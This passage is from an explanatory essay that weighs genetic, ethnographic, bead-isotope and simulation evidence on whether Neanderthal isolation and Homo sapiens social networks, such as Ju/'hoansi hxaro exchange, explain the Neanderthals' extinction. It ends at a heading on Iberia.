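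The best evidence for isolation in western Europe comes from a man nicknamed Thorin. In 2015, excavators began to find his remains, including parts of his jaw, 31 teeth and several finger bones, at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône valley in southern France. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* reports that about 7 percent of his genome lay in runs of at least 5 million letters, including 1.5 percent in runs longer than 20 million. The 7 percent total is close to the 6 percent expected for a child of first cousins, although his parents may have been related through many distant ancestors instead. It is not directly comparable with the figures for the Altai and Vindija Neanderthals, because it leaves out shorter runs and comes from a less complete genome.

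The researchers estimate that Thorin's lineage split from that of the Vindija woman about 103,000 years ago, and they found no sign of later mixing with her lineage or with other late Neanderthals. Because Thorin lived between 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, they concluded that his people had stayed genetically isolated for about 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions. The stone tools from his layers also differ from those of neighbouring regions. The researchers contrast this with early Homo sapiens, who they think made similar tools on both sides of the Mediterranean.

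The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, rejects the idea that two groups lived side by side for thousands of generations without mixing. The date of a split shows when two sets of ancestors separated, but not where they lived afterwards. Hawks thinks it more likely that the ancestors of the Vindija woman lived further east for most of that time and then spread into western Europe. If so, the two populations might have been neighbours for only a short part of the 50,000 years.

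The genetic results fit this explanation quite well. The original researchers suggest that relatives of the Vindija woman expanded into western Europe during the Neanderthals' last 10,000 years. They also found that Thorin's closest known relative came from Gibraltar, more than 1,200 kilometres away. The Gibraltar genome is of poor quality, but if the link is real, Thorin's lineage once lived across much of southwestern Europe.

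Hawks also compares Thorin with living people. Thorin's genome is about as homozygous as those of people in traditional societies where cousins often marry. Some African peoples descend from populations that separated more than 50,000 years ago, so a deep split is not unusual among humans. Thorin's DNA is therefore not evidence of a way of life unknown in Homo sapiens, though these comparisons don't show that his people had many outside contacts.

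There is also some doubt about Thorin's age. Geneticists can estimate when someone lived from the number of mutations in their mitochondrial DNA, and this method originally placed Thorin about 100,000 years ago. If that were right, he would have lived soon after his lineage split off, and there would be no long isolation to explain. Radiocarbon and uranium dating of his remains support the later date, as do chemical traces in a tooth, which fit a cold, open landscape. The later date is more likely, but the mismatch makes the figure of 50,000 years less certain than it appeared in headlines.

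A single genome cannot show how many other Neanderthals were isolated. The same researchers examined a Neanderthal from Les Cottés, also in France, who lived about 43,000 years ago. This individual was mostly related to other late Neanderthals but had some ancestors from a lineage that had split off about 89,000 years ago, so at least one long-separated group had children with its neighbours.

### Connected Neanderthals in Belgium and France

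In June 2026, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published the largest genetic study so far of Neanderthals who lived shortly before the species disappeared. They studied 27 bones and teeth from Belgium and France, mostly from caves around the river Meuse. According to Nature Asia, these remains came from at least 11 people. One was a woman from Goyet cave in Belgium who lived about 45,000 years ago, and her DNA was good enough for a detailed genome.

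The researchers found no close inbreeding, and most of these Neanderthals were more closely related to one another than to late Neanderthals elsewhere. According to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026), this points to strong connections within the region. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said that the Siberian picture "cannot simply be applied to all Neandertals".

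Like all Neanderthals, these people were still less genetically diverse than Homo sapiens. But the Goyet woman was no less diverse than earlier Neanderthals, and harmful mutations did not build up in late Neanderthals over time. This is good evidence against the idea that inbreeding gradually made Neanderthals in this region too unhealthy to survive.

Massilani and colleagues provide further evidence of links across western Europe. They measured F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations rather than within them. F<sub>ST</sub> was close to zero between the Goyet woman and the Vindija woman, who lived more than 900 kilometres apart, but 0.30 between the western Neanderthals and the two from Denisova Cave. That is slightly higher than the 0.27 between the Mbuti of central Africa and the highlanders of New Guinea, who are among the most genetically different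 peoples alive today.

The low figure for Goyet and Vindija could reflect regular contact or a recent common origin. Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* reports that the northwestern Neanderthals separated from other known Neanderthals only about 54,000 years ago. After 9,000 years apart, two populations might still be very similar even if nobody had travelled between them. The absence of close inbreeding is therefore stronger evidence of connections within the region than the similarity to Vindija is of connections across the continent.

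It is uncertain how typical these people were. They came from one region, and Thorin, who lived only several hundred kilometres to the south, belonged to a different population. The people at Goyet may not represent a single local community, because other Neanderthals butchered and ate some of them and may have chosen outsiders.

### One maternal line across Europe

Three months earlier, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) had published a study of mitochondrial DNA, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, that seemed to give a very different picture. They sequenced ten new samples and compared them with 49 published ones. Of the 22 late Neanderthals, 20 belonged to a single branch of the maternal family tree, although they came from places as far apart as Spain and the Caucasus. The exceptions were Thorin and the person from Les Cottés.

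The branch began to divide about 65,000 years ago (likely range 76,000 to 56,000), after a very cold period when archaeological sites became concentrated in southern France. Fotiadou and colleagues think that most other Neanderthal lineages in Europe died out and that the descendants of one surviving group later spread across the continent. The maternal lineages at Goyet alone are about as varied as those from the whole of Europe, as we would expect if the spread was fairly recent.

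They also used the number of mutations separating the lineages to estimate how the effective population size had changed. It began to fall sharply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared. Cosimo Posth, one of the researchers, said in the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Europe’s Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (2026) that low genetic diversity, and possibly the later isolation of small groups, may have contributed to the extinction.

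#### How both results can be right

Mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother, so of the up to 1,024 ancestors a person has ten generations back, only one supplied it. A maternal lineage ends whenever a woman has no daughters, even if she has many sons who pass on the rest of her genome. A couple carries four copies of each ordinary chromosome but only one set of mitochondrial DNA that they can pass on, so chance removes maternal lineages about four times as fast as variants on those chromosomes. A population can therefore lose nearly all its maternal lineages and still keep much of its other genetic variation.

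The two studies also concern different periods. The uniform maternal lineages go back to about 65,000 years ago, some 20,000 years (about 690 generations of 29 years) before the Goyet woman was born. Runs of homozygosity from ancestors that old would average only 0.07 cM, far too short to count as signs of inbreeding. The absence of long runs shows only that her parents and their recent ancestors were not close relatives. A few survivors could have founded the population, and their descendants could then have spread out and mated over a wide area.

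The later decline is harder to reconcile with a stable, connected population, but the dates allow for both. The Goyet woman lived about 45,000 years ago, just before the estimated decline, so her genome could not show it. Some of the other people from Goyet lived a little later, but their DNA is less complete and provides a weaker test. The remaining groups can also stay connected for a while after a population shrinks.

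The decline is less certain than the maternal family tree. It is estimated from a single type of DNA, and Fotiadou and colleagues acknowledge that only more complete genomes can show how far one population replaced another. The apparent decline could also reflect a change in how the population was divided, as Henrich and colleagues warned about earlier genetic estimates. The estimate agrees with the date of the Neanderthals' disappearance, but it can't show whether isolation caused the decline or resulted from it.

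### Ranis and Zlatý kůň

Homo sapiens was also living in small groups in central Europe about 45,000 years ago. Geneticists have sequenced DNA from several people at Ranis in Germany and from a woman at Zlatý kůň in Czechia. The sites are about 200 kilometres apart, but the woman was distantly related to some of the people at Ranis, and they all belonged to the same small, isolated population.

This population, which has no descendants today, split from the ancestors of other people outside Africa earlier than any other group geneticists have identified. Both this population and those ancestors carried DNA from the same episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals, about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago, so the split was no earlier than that.

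These people are a better comparison for late Neanderthals than the people of Sunghir, who lived about 11,000 years later. They had family ties across 200 kilometres, the kind of link the network hypothesis predicts, yet their population died out. Evidence of connections within a population therefore does not show that it was large enough, or had enough contact with others, to survive. Some of the first Homo sapiens groups in Europe disappeared as completely as the Neanderthals did, so belonging to the species did not guarantee a wide network.

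### How strong is the contrast?

Neanderthals probably chose partners from smaller pools, on average, than Homo sapiens. All four Neanderthals in the table are more than twice as homozygous as the most homozygous early Homo sapiens, and even the Vindija woman, from one of the larger western groups, has a level of 14 percent. Neanderthal populations also diverged genetically faster than Homo sapiens populations have. Eastern and western Neanderthals had about 115,000 years of separate change, adding both branches together. The Mbuti and the New Guinea highlanders have had between 260,000 and 440,000 years, yet they are slightly more alike than the two Neanderthal groups were.

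The sample of Homo sapiens in the table is weak, however, because only the man from Siberia lived at the same time as Neanderthals. The other two lived in Luxembourg and Germany about 10,000 and 7,000 years ago, at least 30,000 years after Neanderthals died out. The people of Sunghir lived closer to the time of Neanderthals, but still too late to show how Homo sapiens lived when the two species met.

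The table also includes a female Denisovan, a member of an Asian population closely related to the Neanderthals. Only 4 percent of her genome lay in runs over 2.5 cM, well within the range for Homo sapiens. One person can't represent all Denisovans, just as the Neanderthal woman from Denisova Cave can't represent all Neanderthals, but the Denisovan genome shows that a population could avoid close inbreeding and still die out, as the Denisovans did.

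Neanderthals in the Altai lived in very small groups, and Thorin's people had little genetic exchange with the other late Neanderthals we know about. But Neanderthals in Belgium and northern France formed a connected regional population at about the time Homo sapiens reached Europe, so any version of the network hypothesis that depends on all Neanderthals being inbred is wrong. There could still have been a smaller difference between the two species in the size or reach of their networks. Population models are needed to test whether that difference would have been enough to decide which species survived.

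### Why genes can't measure the exchange of ideas

DNA contains evidence of contact only if the contact led to children and those children left descendants whose remains we have. Visiting teachers, trading partners and allies who helped in a bad winter may therefore have left no genetic trace.

Groups also need much less contact to stay genetically similar than to learn from each other. In a standard model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, many groups of equal size exchange migrants at random. The expected F<sub>ST</sub> is 1/(1 + 4m), where m is the number of migrants who join each group and have children there in a generation. With one migrant per generation it is 0.20, and with ten it is about 0.02, whether the groups have 50 members or 5,000. One new spouse per generation, or every 29 years, is therefore enough to keep two groups from becoming very different genetically. So little contact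 would be a poor way to spread a craft that takes years of practice, particularly if the newcomer had never learned it.

At Chagyrskaya, women who moved between communities could have brought any skills they had learned as girls. We don't know whether Neanderthal women made stone tools or hunted large animals, so we can't tell which skills travelled with them. The Altai communities at Chagyrskaya and Okladnikov were genetically distinct, but their stone tools belong to the same tradition, which archaeologists have found at only three sites. Either the two communities learned from one another or both inherited the tradition from the same ancestors. Denisova Cave, about 100 kilometres away, has a different Middle Paleolithic tradition.

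Fotiadou and colleagues note that late Neanderthals across Europe had very similar maternal lineages but made quite different kinds of objects. Gravettian people, however, shared many styles despite partly different ancestry. Genetic relationships are therefore an unreliable guide to who learned from whom in either species.

Geneticists have repeatedly found Neanderthal ancestors in early Homo sapiens, but no recent Homo sapiens ancestors in late Neanderthals. If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian ornaments after seeing those of Homo sapiens, they took ideas from people who left no detectable trace in late Neanderthal DNA. The researchers who studied Thorin think that Homo sapiens made the Châtelperronian instead, in which case the ornaments are not evidence of exchange.

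We also cannot use effective population size as the number of learners in Henrich's formula. Sunghir's effective size of 200 to 500 describes the population in which people's ancestors found partners over many generations. The number of people who taught one another to carve ivory could have been much smaller, if only a few families knew how, or much larger, if carvers visited groups they never intermarried with.

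## Exchange partners as insurance: the Ju/'hoansi and ostrich eggshell beads

Flint, beads and DNA can be evidence of contact between groups, but they don't show whether people took each other in when food ran out. The best evidence of such help comes from the Ju/'hoansi, a San people of the Kalahari Desert in Botswana and Namibia. About 2,000 of them lived mainly by foraging until the mid-1970s, and they exchanged gifts with chosen partners in a system called hxaro. Most archaeologists who write about exchange among ancient foragers use hxaro as their model.

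### How hxaro worked

Between 1973 and 1975, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner interviewed 59 Ju/'hoan adults, who named a total of 955 hxaro (exchange) partnerships. Wiessner's *Connecting the connected* (2007) reports that the average person had 16 partners, with a range of 2 to 42, and that partners lived up to 200 kilometres away. People gave beadwork, arrows and clothing, but not food. The recipient gave something back later, and no rule set the timing, quantity or quality of the return gift. Wiessner also asked people about everything they owned, and 69 percent of it had come from hxaro partners.

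A partnership was a promise of help, and a gift was a sign that the partnership was still active. Tci!xo N!a, who lived in the village of /Kae/kae, said in 1974 that the giver of a fine gift "holds me in her heart and will see me through hard times".

When food or water failed, a family moved to a partner's camp for as long as necessary. The visitors hunted and gathered there, so they added to the camp's food as well as eating it. Few camps could support a large party for long, so families went in different directions, some to the husband's partners and some to the wife's. Marriage rules meant that spouses almost never had a partner in common, so a couple with average networks could turn to about 32 people.

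In censuses from 1967–68 and 1973–74, 93 percent of extended visits were to hxaro partners. Wiessner (2007) estimates that the average person spent 3.3 months a year in partners' camps. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks*, give 4.4 months for 1974 and an average of 15 partners. By either estimate, people used these partnerships often, but the figures cover visits of all kinds, so they don't measure how much food a family gained in a particular drought.

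People inherited about 45 percent of their partnerships. When a parent died, the children gave the parent's possessions to his or her remaining partners and asked them to continue the relationship. Partners tended to live where food and water were plentiful and resources complemented those at home.

### The arithmetic of pooling

A simple formula shows why it matters where partners live. Suppose k families have the same average harvest and divide everything they collect equally. Each harvest has a variance of σ², which measures how much it fluctuates from year to year. The correlation between any two harvests is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

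The combined harvest has a variance of kσ² from the families' separate swings, plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from their tendency to swing together. Each family receives 1/k of the total, which divides the variance by k². The variance of a share, as a fraction of the variance of one family's own harvest, is therefore:

(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With ten partners, counting the family itself, 10 percent of the variance remains if ρ is 0, and 55 percent if ρ is 0.5.

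| Families sharing | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

As the number of families grows, the remaining variance falls toward ρ but never below it. Two families with unrelated harvests are better protected than any number of families whose harvests have a correlation of 0.5.

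Suppose that harvests follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and that a family goes hungry below 60. A family on its own would go hungry about one year in 11. If ten families pooled their harvests, and the correlation between harvests was 0.5, they would go hungry about one year in 28. If the ten harvests were unrelated, they would go hungry less than once in 10,000 years. The average harvest is 100 in all three cases, so the benefit comes entirely from avoiding the worst years.

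Neighbours depend on the same rain and the same herds, so their harvests are likely to be closely correlated. If nine neighbouring families pool harvests that have a correlation of 0.5, each family still faces 55.6 percent of the variance it would face alone. Adding a tenth neighbour would lower this to 55 percent, while adding a partner far enough away to have an unrelated harvest would lower it to 46 percent, about 17 times as large an improvement. That could easily justify the gifts and a walk of several days.

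Hungry Ju/'hoansi families moved to where the food was instead of dividing it equally across the Kalahari, so each family needed at least one partner who had enough. If food fails in any given area one year in four, and failures are unrelated, a family's own area and those of three partners will all fail together only once in 256 years. If the four areas always fail together, this will happen one year in four. A few well-placed partners could therefore be enough, though more would be safer, since some would be away or already have guests. Wiessner and Huang conclude that hxaro worked because conditions varied enough across the region.

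### Imported beads in highland Lesotho

Ostrich eggshell beads were among the gifts that the Ju/'hoansi most liked to exchange, and the word *hxaro* also means ostrich eggshell beadwork. The beads survive well in the ground, so archaeologists have used them to look for similar exchange in the distant past.

Brian Stewart and his colleagues studied beads from Sehonghong and Melikane, two rock shelters in the mountains of Lesotho, for *Ostrich eggshell bead strontium isotopes reveal persistent macroscale social networking* (2020). Eggshell, like the Neanderthal teeth from Payre, contains strontium from local food, and the ratio between two forms of strontium depends on the bedrock. The Lesotho highlands are made of relatively young lava, with older rocks exposed further out in rough rings. A bead with the strontium ratio of an older rock therefore probably came from further away.

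*Making connections* (Mitchell, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 27 beads, 16 from Sehonghong and 11 from Melikane. None was local. Most came from at least 109 to 164 kilometres away, and three from more than 325 kilometres. These are straight-line distances to the nearest plausible source, so the beads may have travelled much further.

Other evidence supports the conclusion that people imported the beads. Excavators at Sehonghong found 529 beads, 517 of them finished and the other 12 nearly so, but no waste from making them. Nineteenth-century records mention no ostriches in these mountains, and two surveys of about 650 rock art sites in and around them found no paintings of ostriches. The case for long distances depends partly on this evidence, because some of the same old rocks also lie much closer, to the east. Mitchell and colleagues rule out an eastern source mainly because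 archaeologists have found almost no eggshell or bead-making waste there.

The claim that these networks lasted for more than 33,000 years is weaker. All the Melikane beads are less than about 3,300 years old, and only one bead, from Sehonghong, is about 33,000 years old. That bead is one of the three that travelled more than 325 kilometres, so it is good evidence that an object from very far away reached the mountains at that time, but not that contact continued for the next 30,000 years.

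Strontium also can't distinguish exchange from travel. Stewart and his colleagues argue that the beads came from people in the drier interior, outside the highlanders' own regional group. This would suit an insurance network, because mountains and dry plains are unlikely to have their worst years at the same time. But highlanders who spent part of the year on the plains could have brought beads home themselves.

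Later finds make wider contacts more likely. Between about 11,500 and 6,500 years ago, people at Sehonghong had beads nearly the same size as those at two shelters in western Lesotho, where people did make beads. The western shelters are no more than 200 kilometres away, less than a week's walk. One of them, Ha Makotoko, also contained three shell beads from the Indian Ocean coast, which lies about 180 kilometres beyond Sehonghong.

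### Bead sizes from Kenya to the Cape

Miller and Wang (2021) make a bolder claim in *Ostrich eggshell beads reveal 50,000-year-old social network in Africa*, a much larger study comparing 1,516 beads from 31 sites in eastern and southern Africa. They reasoned that a bead's maker chooses its width and the size of its hole, and that people in contact tend to make similar choices.

| Period (years ago) | Eastern Africa | Southern Africa | Miller and Wang's interpretation |
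|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 33,000 | About 6.9 mm wide | 6.7 mm | Contact over more than 3,000 km |
| 33,000 to 19,000 | Little change | Almost no beads | Contact breaks down |
| 19,000 to 2,000 | Little change | About 4.5 mm | Separate traditions |
| From 2,000 | Little change | Some larger beads | Herders bring new contact |

Miller and Wang suggest that bead-making began in eastern Africa and spread south. They link the later separation to a change in the tropical rains that dried out eastern Africa and flooded the land around the Zambezi River, which lies between the two regions. If they are right, *Homo sapiens* had a network thousands of kilometres long when Neanderthals were disappearing, although it was on another continent.

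The evidence for early contact is thin. Only 14 of the southern beads are more than 33,000 years old, and 12 of those come from Border Cave in South Africa. Mitchell and colleagues point out that two of the 12 are unfinished, so Miller and Wang should have excluded them under their own rules. Mitchell and colleagues would also exclude a bead from White Paintings Shelter in Botswana, because the sediment there is disturbed. That leaves 11 beads from a period of at least 10,000 years.

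With so few beads, a test could easily miss a real difference between the regions. Miller and Wang got a p-value of 0.052, which means that if the regions had the same bead sizes, samples would differ at least this much about one time in 20. They did not count this as a difference because their threshold was 0.01. Finding no clear difference in a small sample is weak evidence that two groups of people were in touch.

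The excavation methods may also have made the regions look more alike. The excavators of Border Cave used a 3-millimetre sieve, which lets through many beads less than 4.5 millimetres wide. Southern beads from later periods average about that size, so any small early beads could have been lost, as at some Aurignacian sites in France.

Even a perfect match in size would not prove contact. Beads from Shuidonggou in northern China, about 31,000 years old, are statistically indistinguishable in size from the early East African ones, and nobody proposes a network between those places. There is also little evidence of a chain of bead-makers between the two African regions. The few sites of the right age in Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe have no ostrich eggshell.

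The claim that contact was lost has similar problems. Mitchell and colleagues count between nine and 24 finished or unfinished southern beads from the period when beads supposedly almost vanished, about as many as Miller and Wang had from the period of contact. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that periodic floods could have stopped people crossing the Zambezi for more than 10,000 years.

The regional difference after 19,000 years ago is much more secure because it rests on hundreds of beads. But people can know their neighbours well and still prefer beads of a different size. Miller and Wang suggest that the thinner eggshell of southern ostriches may have encouraged people to make smaller beads. The Lesotho study has only 27 beads, but it is stronger evidence for long-distance contact because strontium gives some indication of where each bead came from.

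### News, marriage, prestige or trade

In 2006 Robert Whallon, who described distant ties as "safety nets", set out why foragers would put so much effort into visits and gifts. People in an unpredictable environment need to know where to find food beyond their usual range, and they need to be welcome there. News goes out of date and friendships fade, so people have to keep renewing both. Whallon called journeys made for this purpose "non-utilitarian mobility", because they don't bring back food or materials. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* interprets the French stone at Peña Capón this way.

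Hxaro fits this account well. Partners could be apart for months or years, and they maintained the relationship with gifts and stories. The two benefits also depend on each other, since news of rain 100 kilometres away is little use to a family that has nobody to stay with there. But Wiessner's figures measure gifts and visits rather than news, so the evidence that information was a main purpose is indirect.

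Parents arranged their children's marriages, and they clearly also used exchange partnerships to find spouses. Some described travelling for one or two years to visit partners and look for a husband or wife for a child. People had about 13 partners when they started a family, about 24 when their first child was old enough to marry, and about 12 in old age. Finding spouses explains the rise in middle age, but not why young parents already had about 13 partners.

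Trade explains these partnerships less well than insurance does. Chains of partners brought metal, pots and glass or shell beads from hundreds of kilometres away, and well-connected people had a better chance of getting them. But traders usually agree on a price and abandon partners who don't pay. The Ju/'hoansi set no price, and they kept up some unproductive partnerships because, as one of them explained, "useless people often have good children".

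Generosity also brought prestige. People who were good at hunting, healing and hxaro had 84 percent of their children living with them, compared with 31 percent for people who were not. However, the Ju/'hoansi put pressure on anyone who tried to gain wealth or power over others, and villagers at /Kae/kae owned only about 21 things each in 1974. Prestige may explain why some people had 40 partners, but it does not explain well why nearly everybody had several and spent months living with them.

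Prestige can matter much more in other exchange networks. The Enga, farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, had an exchange cycle called the Tee, which by the 1930s involved about 40,000 people and hundreds of thousands of pigs. A few leading families organised it and passed that role from father to son. An archaeologist who found only the goods could mistake a network like this for mutual insurance.

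The Lesotho beads could also have been prestigious. San peoples associate ostriches with healing and supernatural power, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the beads were especially desirable in places where people had never seen the bird. Insurance reasonably explains why people in a dry, unpredictable interior would want friends in the mountains, but this explanation relies on the comparison with hxaro. Researchers could test it by checking whether more beads moved in harsh periods, though 27 beads are far too few to settle the matter. A researcher quoted in Science News' *An ancient social safety net in Africa was built on beads* expects no such pattern, arguing that exchange encourages valuable cooperation in stable climates too.

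### When the insurance fails

Partners give little protection when a disaster affects everybody. With a correlation of 0.9, ten partners still leave 91 percent of the variance, and adding ten more makes almost no difference. A drought across the whole Kalahari, or a sudden cold period across Europe, would leave families with nowhere better to go. People could extend their networks further, but the journey would eventually become too long for a hungry family with children.

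Hosts also have to be able to support visitors. By 1997 the Ju/'hoansi had about half as many hxaro partners as in 1974, and by 2018 few people knew of hxaro except from stories. Wiessner and Huang explain that families had settled in permanent villages and soon used up the wild food nearby. Visitors could no longer feed themselves, and their hosts were reluctant to share food they had bought. A long famine could also leave foragers without their hosts' support when they most needed it.

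Even in good years, people have to make gifts, travel and put up guests to maintain their networks. Wiessner and Huang add that the old networks gave individuals security but did not build stable communities that acted together. Visitors can also carry infections from camp to camp, and a disease that would have died out in one isolated band could spread through a region. This danger is greater in an insurance network because people visit most when they are already weak from hunger.

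Alliances can help people avoid violence, though they can also draw them into other people's quarrels. Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, describes how the Ju/'hoansi could escape a serious conflict by moving to separate camps, which is easier for people with friends elsewhere. Among the Enga, warfare between clans made travel so dangerous that only people with long-established connections could safely go far, so a network is least likely to form where strangers are most dangerous.

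We also cannot assume that all *Homo sapiens* had something like hxaro. Formal gift exchange like this is not universal even among San peoples, and the Ache and Hadza did not practise long-distance trade. Wiessner and Huang think hxaro may have been unusually structured because food and water were so unevenly distributed in the Kalahari.

Nobody has been able to run a comparable test on Neanderthals. They left no eggshell beads, and the few shells they coloured or collected are too rare to reveal a pattern of exchange. Some of the flint Neanderthals used at Champ Grand came from as far away as the most distant hxaro partners lived, or a little further, so some Neanderthals covered distances at which this kind of insurance could work. We don't know whether they had partners there. If Neanderthals took in hungry neighbours without exchanging durable gifts, archaeologists would have almost no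 way to detect it.

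## Simulated Europe: do connected groups survive and isolated ones die out?

Archaeologists can't tell whether Neanderthals took in hungry neighbours, but they can use computer simulations to estimate how much such contacts would have mattered. Researchers place simulated bands across Ice Age Europe and change how easily the bands can reach one another, while keeping everything else the same. The results show only what could have happened. Researchers using these models have explained the Neanderthals' disappearance in several ways, and connections between groups play a different part in each explanation.

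### From climate to the number of people

The largest simulation so far appeared in November 2026. In *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026) first estimated how many people each part of Europe could feed. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, they made an estimate for every 1,000 years from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago, using climate simulations and animal remains from archaeological and fossil sites.

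Climate affects how much plants grow, and plant growth limits the number of grazing animals. Other predators ate some of those animals, so the team accounted for this too. The result was a map of carrying capacity, the number of people each area could support.

In an earlier study, *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023) found that Neanderthals disappeared before Homo sapiens arrived, or just afterwards, in continental regions where plant growth was low or unstable. The two species overlapped for longer where plant growth was high and steady. The overlap also tended to be longer where the land could support more small and medium-sized herbivores, which suggests that prey might matter. These were correlations, so they could not show what would have happened if Homo sapiens had stayed away.

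For the 2026 study, the team placed simulated human groups on the map. The groups grew or shrank, moved and met one another, and some died out. Connectivity depended on how far apart the groups were and how far people travelled. One setting was logistical mobility, the archaeological term for trips from a camp to fetch food or materials.

### Few newcomers or many

Plant growth in Europe fell sharply between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, and prey became more scattered. Rueda (2026) reports in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* that when the team simulated only this change, Neanderthals disappeared from some regions and retreated towards the west and south, but rarely died out entirely. In runs where Homo sapiens arrived but remained few, Neanderthals died out only about 2 percent of the time.

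In the simulations, extinction became much more likely when the Homo sapiens population was large and spread into land where Neanderthals already lived. Homo sapiens reached densities up to 25 percent higher than Neanderthals did, especially in central and eastern Europe. Most simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which fits the archaeological dates fairly well.

Neanderthals died out in 16 percent of the runs with high logistical mobility, and far more often when their mobility was low. Isolated bands were more vulnerable to both bad climate and chance swings in births and deaths.

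It is less clear how often Neanderthals died out overall. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that the team sorted the runs with a classification tree, which splits cases into branches by the conditions that best predict the outcome. Neanderthals reportedly died out in 98.2 percent of the 12,982 runs in one branch. If these were the runs with many Homo sapiens, this is compatible with the 2 percent figure, and Neanderthals died out in at least 82 percent of all runs. But if the report reversed the outcome, and Neanderthals survived in 98.2 percent of that branch, they died out in at most 18 percent of all runs.

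Both totals depend on how many runs the team devoted to each scenario, so neither is the probability that Neanderthals would die out in real life. More runs with large Homo sapiens populations would have produced more extinctions. Comparisons between scenarios are more informative because they show which conditions affected the outcome.

### Why newcomers did not need an advantage

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues conclude that the arrival of Homo sapiens made Neanderthal extinction more likely even if Homo sapiens had no selective advantage. After a cold period, surviving Neanderthals would normally have spread back into the land they had lost. If Homo sapiens were already living there, Neanderthals had less chance to recover.

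A much simpler model, based on one that the ecologist Richard Levins proposed in 1969, shows how this works. It divides a landscape into territories that each hold one group or none. Groups die out at a rate *e*, and each group sends out settlers at a rate *c*, though they succeed only if they reach an empty territory. If Homo sapiens permanently holds a share *h* of the territories, the share held by Neanderthals settles at:

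1 − h − e/c

If this is zero or less, they die out. Suppose that 10 percent of Neanderthal groups die out in each generation, and that *c* is 0.25 for poorly connected groups and 0.5 for well-connected ones.

| Territories held by Homo sapiens | Held by Neanderthals, poorly connected | Held by Neanderthals, well connected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% |

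In the bottom row, the poorly connected Neanderthals die out even though 40 percent of the territories are free, because their groups disappear faster than they can resettle the empty territories. The formula doesn't make Homo sapiens better at hunting or more intelligent. It would work the same way with the two species swapped, so a poorly connected Homo sapiens population could die out too, as the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň did.

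In the large simulation, too, connectivity was the key factor in how stable the populations of both species were. This supports the network hypothesis's claim that connections help groups survive, but it does not show that Homo sapiens had more connections. Rueda's summary that "our" social networks made the difference therefore goes too far. Vidal-Cordasco did say that the simulations matched the archaeological record much better once they included both the spread of Homo sapiens and differences in connectivity between groups. But a good match can't show that the real groups were connected in that way, because other combinations of settings might fit equally well.

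A 25 percent higher density would not by itself have given Homo sapiens a very different network. If bands were evenly spaced and equal in size, neighbours would be about 11 percent closer together, for example 77 kilometres apart instead of 86. In Henrich's formula, 25 percent more learners would add only 0.22β to the change in skill per generation.

The simulation also includes only some of the benefits of a network. Contact between bands lets people move and keeps populations going, much as a wide mating network would. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether contact helped people preserve skills or combine inventions.

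### Linked habitat and actual contact

*Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, April 2026) compared how well the two species' habitats were linked. The team used species distribution models, which ecologists use to predict where an animal could live from the places where people have recorded it. For ancient humans, the records are archaeological sites. The models classify other places as suitable if their conditions, such as climate and terrain, are similar to those the sites have in common. The team then mapped the links between suitable regions in four scenarios, two for each species.

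The most suitable areas for Neanderthals were less well linked than those for Homo sapiens, according to ScienceAlert. However, Burke and colleagues found tenuous links mainly for Neanderthals in southeastern Europe, and they concluded that several causes contributed to the replacement. Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* reports that the likely causes differed between western and eastern Europe, and that the two species' suitable habitats never overlapped by more than 5 percent. This small overlap makes competition for the same land a weak explanation for the replacement across the whole continent.

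Some press reports simplified this. IFLScience, for example, wrote that Homo sapiens had built far-reaching social networks, while Neanderthals were too dispersed and isolated to survive. Burke had also described networks as a "safety net" that gave people partnerships, information about resources and, in a crisis, temporary access to other territories. This reasonably explains why contact would help, and it resembles what Wiessner recorded among the Ju/'hoansi, but the maps don't show whether anyone in Ice Age Europe had such arrangements.

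Linked habitat does not necessarily mean contact between people. Two good hunting valleys may lie side by side while the people in them avoid or fight each other. People may also cross poor country to see friends, as the Ju/'hoansi did. A gap between suitable regions makes regular visits harder, but it is not evidence that nobody made them.

The maps may also partly reflect the networks they are supposed to explain. If people with distant allies could live in harsher places, archaeologists would find their sites there, and a model based on those sites would mark similar land as suitable. Their habitat would then look larger and better linked because they had a good network. Uneven excavation could also create false gaps in the habitat, since a model has little data on conditions where nobody has found a site.

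Ancient DNA gives some independent evidence of contact. Late Neanderthals in Belgium and France were not closely inbred, which fits the finding that the weak links were mainly in the southeast. But the woman from Vindija in Croatia, much closer to the southeast, was genetically very similar to the woman from Goyet in Belgium. If Neanderthals in southeastern Europe were isolated, their isolation may have been recent or may not have extended to Croatia.

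#### A different result for Iberia

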